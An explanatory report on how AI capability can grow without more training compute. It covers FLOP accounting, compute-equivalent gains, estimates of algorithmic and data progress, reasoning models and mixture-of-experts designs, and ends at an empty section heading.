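# Memory, coordination between models and new architectures as sources of AI capability beyond raw computation

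## What does it mean to gain ability without more computation?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do assistants that write software or search the literature for hours at a time. Developers have improved the models largely by using more computation to train bigger networks on more text for longer. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the AI company Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

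A developer can also try to get more out of each unit of computation. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which the company credits to rapid progress in algorithms. Longer-lasting memory, cooperation between several models and new network designs could bring similar gains. Checking whether they do requires carefully counting the computation used, because a higher score that comes from more computation is not a gain in efficiency, and the extra computation is easy to overlook.

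### Tokens, parameters and the transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), which are numbers learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program compares the model's predictions with the token that came next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success.

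Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in their information in proportion to the scores, so the vector for "it" can include information from the noun the pronoun refers to. The second, the feed-forward step, transforms each token's vector separately through large matrix multiplications and contains most of the model's parameters.

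A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. Long contexts require a lot of computation because attention compares every token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and one of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion. The software keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process them again for each new one. The cache grows with the length of the text.

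An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a program, reads the result into its context window and continues. A long job can run to millions of tokens. Much of what follows concerns agents because they have the most to gain from memory and from dividing work.

### Counting the operations

Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and two rules of thumb cover most cases. To process one token, a transformer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. Inference, the use of a finished model, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. In some designs, only part of the network is active for each token. Training requires the same forward pass plus a backward pass,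 which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also uses this formula.

Training a model with 8 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 600 million times less. But training happens once, while inference happens at every use. By these rules, total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, and a popular model reaches that point. Both rules leave out the pairwise comparisons in attention, an omission that is serious for very long texts but harmless for short ones.

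### Loss

Researchers usually compare two methods by the loss of the resulting models, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", does the same for the other tokens, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 3.0 for a probability of one in twenty. The average is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

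Small differences in this number matter a great deal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's account, the typical probability of the right token rose from roughly 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

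Loss cannot fall to zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the lowest achievable loss on one large collection of text was 1.69. Using their constants, Gundlach and colleagues give the compute needed to reach a loss L as 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP divided by (L − 1.69) to the power 6.5. Halving the distance to 1.69 therefore takes about 90 times the compute, and a new method that shortens the distance by only a tenth reduces loss as much as doubling the compute. This is why researchers prefer to convert differences in loss into differences in compute.

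Loss is an incomplete guide to ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it describes the model after pretraining and does not depend on reinforcement learning. That omission can matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Loss figures from different laboratories are also hard to compare because they vary with the data and with how each laboratory splits text into tokens, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes.

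Loss works well for comparing a new network design with an old one if both are trained and tested on the same text. It is useless for judging an agent's notebook or a team of agents, because these don't change the underlying model's loss. Researchers have to judge them by success at tasks, and task scores are noisier than loss and harder to convert into an equivalent amount of compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

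Suppose an old training recipe needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10²¹. The new recipe needs a quarter of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 4. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for measuring improvements that developers add after training. Gundlach and colleagues defined the gain as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. In the example, C is 10²² FLOP and f(C) is 4.

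The gain is expressed as a function because it may change with the amount of compute. For example, a developer must divide a budget between a larger model and more training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that switching from a 2020 rule for this division to a 2022 rule produced a gain of a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's much larger PaLM. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, include among such scale-dependent gains methods that do harm at small scale and help only at larger scale, for which f(C) starts below 1. If the old method stops improving altogether, no amount of compute would let it catch up, and the gain is undefined.

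The measured gain from better training methods can depend on the scale of training, even when the same two sets of methods are compared. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the gain is a factor of about 3.3. If the company instead used the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, and the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain would be a factor of 2.5. Both figures are correct, so a reported gain is not very informative without the scale at which it was measured.

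Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, defines effective compute as actual training compute multiplied by the gain. A developer who uses 10²² FLOP with the new recipe above has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOP, provided the gain is still 4 at that size. Hernandez and Brown had already used the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compared the compute used to train the models of 2018 with the compute needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they were equally capable.

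Researchers outside the large companies can seldom train models with and without an improvement at several sizes, so they often work from published results. Davidson, Denain and colleagues look for a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger model without it. If the smaller model took 10²² FLOP to train and the larger one 5 × 10²², the improvement is equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in training compute. This is a sensible shortcut, though the two models may also differ in their training data, and the ratio covers only training compute.

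A falling loss curve does not by itself show that models have gained ability without more computation. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But OpenAI published its figures by date, without the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the faster fall came from better methods and how much from more compute. Raschka therefore asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

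### What FLOP leave out

Counting operations is convenient because the count does not depend on the machine. Real systems also use other resources, and a method can use less of one but more of another.

Memory and data movement are often tighter limits than arithmetic. The model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes, and the chip has to read all of them to write a single token. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations and reads 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, needs 16 millionths of a second for the arithmetic and about 5 thousandths for the reading, some 300 times longer. Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. But a method that halves the FLOP and leaves the reading unchanged may not make the model any faster. Conversely, Gundlach and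 colleagues mention FlashAttention, a way of organizing the attention step that saves time and energy with the same number of FLOP.

Reducing the compute used to train a model can increase the compute needed to run it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared the common practice of training a model until it almost stops improving with training a larger model and stopping early. It predicted that the larger model would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, a gain of almost 3. But the larger model would have 2.7 times as many parameters, so by the 2N rule it would need 2.7 times as much compute to process each token. This extra compute cancels the training saving once users have put slightly more tokens through the model than the longer training run contained. A commercial chatbot is almost certain to reach that point, though a research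 prototype may never do so.

Elapsed time and money don't always rise and fall with computation. Ten copies of a model working in parallel can finish sooner than one copy while using more computation in total. The cost of a method depends on the price of chips and electricity, how busy the machines are and what the provider charges, so a method may be cheap for a company with idle hardware and expensive for its customers.

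### Matched budgets and how they go wrong

A matched-budget comparison avoids loose counting by allowing each system the same amount of a stated resource. The choice of resource matters. A model with 80 billion active parameters uses ten times as many FLOP per token as a model with 8 billion, so allowing both the same number of tokens gives the larger model ten times the computation.

The most common fault is a weak baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters in response to its prediction errors. Many papers had claimed that other optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard one. Several of those papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues changed one of these settings, the learning rate, which controls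 the size of each adjustment, and AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A claimed twofold speedup could therefore come entirely from tuning only the new method.

Giving two optimizers the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. Lion works best when weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, is about 0.6, while the best value for AdamW is about 0.1. Wen and colleagues tuned each of eleven optimizers separately and compared them on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. None beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4, and at the largest size the advantage shrank to 1.1. They also found that the ranking could flip late in a run, so a comparison halfway through may pick the wrong winner. Semenov and colleagues ranked the leading optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attributed mostly to the amount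 of text processed per adjustment. That amount depends partly on the available hardware.

Extra compute at inference is easier to overlook. If a system writes ten answers and submits the most common one, a technique called self-consistency, it uses about ten times the compute of a model that answers once. A fair comparison would give the older system ten answers too. Reasoning models raise the same issue on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but these models produce far longer outputs at every use. Whether they save compute overall depends on how often people use them, which a figure for training compute doesn't include.

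A model can also depend on compute that was used to train another model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capability of its predecessor BERT with 3% of the training compute. However, DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. This method saves compute for someone who already has the larger model, but the result does not show that anyone could have reached BERT's level from scratch with 3% of the compute.

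### Three sources of gain

New architectures change the network itself to cut the FLOP per token in both training and inference. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, which lowers N in both rules of thumb. Other designs make fewer comparisons in attention, or fetch stored vectors from a large table, called a lookup memory, instead of computing them. These designs usually need more memory, because the unused experts and the table still have to be stored. Testing a design is expensive because it requires training a model, and the shrinking advantage of the optimizers suggests that results from small models alone may not be reliable.

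Longer-lasting memory mainly saves inference compute. An ordinary model keeps nothing from one session to the next because its weights stay fixed and its context window starts empty, so it has to repeat work it has already done. An agent with external memory writes notes outside the model and reads them back when it needs them. With test-time learning, the system changes some of the model's weights during use. Both methods also use compute, and a note that the agent never reads saves none. If writing a note takes 2,000 tokens, reading it takes 500, and each reading saves the agent 1,500 tokens of work, the savings equal the tokens used after two readings.

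Coordination between models does not change training compute. Several models, or several copies of one, share a task, often with an orchestrator that divides the work among the others. The hope is that existing models, with some additional inference, can do what would otherwise have required training a larger one, and finish sooner because the workers run in parallel. Inference compute can also fall if small models handle the routine parts or if each worker reads only its share of the material. Ten workers reading 10,000 tokens each make a tenth as many attention comparisons in total as one model reading all 100,000. However, the instructions and reports passed between models use additional compute, as does any work that two workers duplicate.

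## How much past progress came from better design?

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a much-cited estimate that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 language model with 1/22,000 of the compute. Later experiments suggest that this gain came from better training text and from one change of architecture whose benefit grew with scale. If it had come from a steady stream of new network designs, the next design would probably bring a large gain too.

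### Fitting a trend to past models

Nobody retrained the models of 2012 at modern scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues instead collected test results for 231 language models on standard collections of text, along with each model's date, size and amount of training text. They started from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to transformers in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest achievable loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly more parameters and more text reduce the loss.

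To allow for progress, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a 2020 model behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. The growth of the two factors together gives the growth in effective compute. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted left-out models well. That version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

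That interval is wider than it looks, because the errors compound. Over nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months produces a gain of about 190, and one of 4.5 months produces a gain of about 17 million. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues described the figure of 22,000, which covers 2014 to 2023, as a naive extrapolation, and they did not directly observe a gain that large anywhere in their data. They also estimated that actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so even if the 22,000 figure is right, extra computation contributed more than better methods.

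Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised the more basic objection that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some have better methods than others, and developers probably decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, part of the benefit of their methods is counted in the fit as a benefit of the extra text, and progress looks slower than it was. The bias runs the other way if good methods let developers use less text.

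The formula for the rate of progress divides by β, so a value of β that is too small inflates the rate. Controlled experiments that hold the training method fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the historical fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means the historical fit overstates the rate about ninefold, and a doubling time of eight months should be six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. The direction of the bias is also unknown. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better methods were used with more text and 93% when they were used with less. Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments that randomly assign methods or compute.

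### Replacing one component at a time

In controlled but non-randomized experiments, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version, retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components made little difference. SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function for the feed-forward step, gave a gain of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing token order, gave 1.44. Schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed by less than 5%. The largest gains came from using AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer (1.67) and from rescaling the vectors before each step of a layer instead of after it (1.87).

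These gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted gain of 3.55 for the modern transformer over the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before transformers. The predicted gain was 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, since the second includes the same four changes as the first.

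Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. An old component in a modern network may do badly for the same reason, which would exaggerate the value of its replacement. The size of this effect is uncertain. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Still, a developer who multiplies the speedups from separate papers will probably overestimate their combined effect.

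### A gain that grows with scale

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token through attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

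The gap widened because the transformer's loss falls faster with added compute than the LSTM's. Gundlach and colleagues took 1.9 as the lowest achievable loss on their text and found that the excess above it is inversely proportional to compute raised to a small power. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By these fits, halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a modern transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later changes helped by a roughly constant factor.

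Gundlach and colleagues identified one other gain that depends on scale, the switch from the 2020 rule for dividing a training budget to the 2022 rule. Under the 2020 rule, most of any increase in compute goes into a larger model. By their version of the formulas, a budget of 10²³ FLOP would train a model with about 220 billion parameters on about 75 billion tokens of text. The 2022 rule increases model size and training text in equal proportion, and the same budget would train a model with about 15 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

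They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023. There they estimated a gain of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7 from the new rule for dividing the budget and 2.6 from everything else. The last figure includes a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts designs. Together these give a total gain of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their shares in logarithms. On this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20, less than hardware improved in a decade under Moore's law.

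The figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budgets of 2023. Small errors in the slopes therefore have large effects. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Exponents also vary between studies. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and split it into tokens differently, found 0.154 for transformers.

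The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. On the other hand, the short training sequences of 128 tokens may have understated the gap, because transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts. Other estimates of the transformer's gain vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 7.2 from historical data, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Hernandez and Brown found a gain of 61 in English-to-French translation, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 for 2017 training budgets. The transformer was clearly a large improvement, but estimates of its gain at the scale of today's models are little better than guesses.

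Gains that depend on scale also make the annual rate of progress depend on the baseline. If a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. The gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so by that measure the growth rate is zero. Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years because budgets grow, without any new invention.

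### Better training text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same collection of web text, so they could not detect any gain from better data. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain, since most of it comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they care about. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a lead author of the 2024 study, finds this plausible. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At a tenfold gain per year, it would be about a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't differ enough to explain that.

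Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text raised the average score by 12 points, while moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, raised it by 3.7.

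Both changes together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. That is only about a third of the 44 times you get by multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7, much as in the comparison between LSTMs and transformers.

These results are compatible with a large gain from the transformer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and Patel and Han looked for the best split between parameters and training text for every recipe, so their comparison excludes both of the scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Together, the two studies suggest that design brought one very large gain, around 2017, and that data contributed more afterward, at least in small models.

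Data quality may matter less in large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb it and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering can even hurt at large scale, because it leaves so little text that the model has to read it dozens of times. The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a collection rich in code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because the benchmarks mostly use ordinary English. Many changes to the recipes also kept large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

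### How fast is the total?

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This figure includes gains from better data and from training after pretraining, so it measures more than progress in network design. Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent methods both contributed. Data seemed the better explanation for the preceding year, since models had improved without much growth in training compute.

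The interval is wide because public data are scarce. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with successively less compute and draw a line through them. With few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got its figure by combining such lines for many levels of capability, with weights its author chose by judgment. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also produced a very wide range of estimates, there are too few suitable models to test whether progress depends on scale.

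| Source | Gain per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Pretraining recipes and text, at 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Pretraining methods without better text, extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About 3 | Pretraining, including better text |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | About 10 | All training, including better text and later stages |
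| MIRI | About 60 | Compute needed to catch up with an earlier model's capability |

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, introduced in 2024, were another large step, and they came from a new way of training and using models, not a new architecture. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across several models and benchmarks, the gain was usually around 10 times, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times.

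Only part of this gain comes from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, which let the researchers separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. They found that the two contributed about equally, or a factor of roughly 3 each for a total gain of 10. Even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended reasoning multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The extra training probably used less than 20% as much compute as the original training, but for a heavily used model, the compute needed to generate the extra tokens may cancel the gain.

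The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score on its general capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, a change that roughly coincided with the appearance of reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the measures that clearly accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

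For the newest models, outsiders rely mostly on the companies' own explanations of what drove progress. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company attributed the score to more compute and organizational investment, and saw no significant acceleration in its overall progress.

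The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave more credit to AI itself. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that these systems help design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own. Both explanations can be true, but neither comes with a breakdown separating the effects of better design from those of better data or more compute.

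### Judging a new architecture from small models

The gain a new architecture shows in small models can greatly understate its gain in large ones. A researcher who compared transformers with LSTMs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP would have measured a roughly eightfold gain, but could not have known from that comparison alone that the gap would keep growing. A developer with little compute would discard a design that helps only at large scale.

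Small tests can also overestimate the benefit of an innovation. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The best alternatives to AdamW likewise lost most of their advantage in larger models.

A small difference in slope can produce either outcome. Suppose the standard design has an exponent of 0.093, and a new design with an exponent of 0.098 matches it at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new design's gap to the lowest achievable loss is only about 1% smaller, which is easy to overlook. If the slopes stay the same up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the new design needs half as much compute as the standard one. Suppose instead that the new design needs half as much compute to match the standard design at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but has an exponent of 0.088. Its advantage disappears by about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and larger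 models perform worse with it than with the standard design.

A convincing test would therefore train both designs at several sizes, across as many orders of magnitude as the budget allows, and tune each design separately at every size. The baseline should be a transformer with the other components developers now use, because a gain over an older recipe may overlap with improvements they have already adopted. Most of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a gain of less than a factor of 2, so the most reasonable first guess for a new architecture is a modest gain that stays roughly constant across sizes. Evidence that the advantage grows with size has to come from the slope, and it is weak if the forecast extends far beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

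## Can a model spend its computation more selectively?

An ordinary transformer, also called a dense model, uses all its parameters for every token, so the compute per token grows in proportion to the model's size. Two designs separate compute per token from model size. A mixture of experts stores many parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. Looped models store fewer parameters and use some of them several times. Mixtures of experts can reach the same loss as dense models with several times less training compute, and leading open models now use them. Looped models save memory, but in the most careful test at equal compute, they predicted text slightly worse than ordinary transformers.

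### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward step of a layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in each such layer and uses 16 of them for each token.

In *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which produces one number per expert, and converts each number to a score between 0 and 1. It selects 16 experts with high scores and divides each of their scores by the total for those 16, which gives weights that add up to 1. Each selected expert transforms the token's vector, and the layer multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. Two more experts, called shared experts, process every token, and the layer adds their output to the sum.

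Choosing the experts takes little computation. The router's matrix has about 6.4 million parameters (7,168 × 896), while the 16 selected experts have about 530 million in total. All 896 experts in a layer have about 30 billion, most of which are not used for any given token.

Training can go wrong if the router favors a few experts early on. Those experts then receive more tokens, improve faster and so receive still more, while the rest take up memory and contribute little. Some developers discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss when the load is uneven. Kimi K3 has an adjustable bias for each expert, which the router adds to that expert's score when choosing which experts to use. In this method, the training software raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many.

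Suppose a router has to choose two of four experts, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Without a bias, it selects the first two and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the third expert has been idle and now has a bias of 0.4 added to its score, its total of 0.7 exceeds the second expert's 0.6, so the router selects the first and third. The bias affects only this selection. The weights still come from the original scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so they are 0.75 and 0.25.

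Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them per token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). By the 2N rule, Kimi K2 needs about 65 billion FLOP per token. A dense model of the same total size would need 2.1 trillion, or 32 times as much. The router selects only 8 of 384 experts, or 2.1%, but the share of parameters used is higher, at 3.1%, because attention and some other parts run for every token.

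A dense model with 1.04 trillion parameters would probably perform better than Kimi K2, so the factor of 32 is not a compute-equivalent gain. The useful comparison is with a dense model that takes the same compute to train. Extra experts can improve a model without raising its FLOP per token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Korean model's developers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion.

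### The gain over dense models

The Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure how much compute this saves (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Greater Leverage*). They call the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model "efficiency leverage".

They tuned mixtures of experts and dense models separately. Mixtures of experts worked best with larger batches of text per adjustment, because each expert learns from only part of the batch. For a given budget, mixtures of experts also did best with less compute per token and more training text than dense models. This may explain why Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixtures of experts fades as models grow. Their experiments used the same amount of text for every model, which probably left the mixtures of experts undertrained.

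Tian and colleagues then kept the compute per token fixed and varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell as the number rose at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and was lowest when only 0.8% of the experts were active. Splitting the experts into more, smaller ones helped only until each expert's internal layer was about a sixth as wide as the token's vector. An earlier study had found that smaller experts were always better, but it used different settings and did not split the experts as finely. The best size also depends on the router, because larger experts do better when it distributes tokens unevenly.

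The gain grows with compute. For a design with 3.1% of its experts active, the team's fitted formula gives a gain of about 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP and just over 7 at 10²² FLOP, an increase of about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. The figure for 10²² FLOP was an extrapolation, so the team tested it by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion. Only 0.85 billion of the second model's parameters were active, so it took about a seventh of the compute to train.

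The two models' final losses differed by less than 0.01. The mixture of experts averaged 45.5 on 34 benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, though a single coding test accounts for about a third of that lead. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and the mixture of experts 35.7. The prediction held up well, but this was only one pair of models, and models with equal average scores can still differ widely on individual tasks.

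A sevenfold gain is far above the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier papers. One of those papers reported slightly less than twofold, and another substantially less. Gundlach and colleagues ran no test of their own because the routing is hard to get right in small models. They also noted that developers had since found better ways to increase the number of experts, but these fell outside the period they studied.

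Both figures can be right, since the Ling design is newer and its gain applies to a large budget. But Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain. If the Ling formula is correct and budgets grow about fourfold a year, efficiency relative to dense transformers rises by about 15% annually, even if nobody improves the design.

The gain probably also depends on having enough text. Mixtures of experts do best with more training text than dense models do, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that they overfit more when the text repeats, fitting the training text at the expense of performance on new text. A developer short of good data may therefore gain less than sevenfold.

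### Costs in memory and communication

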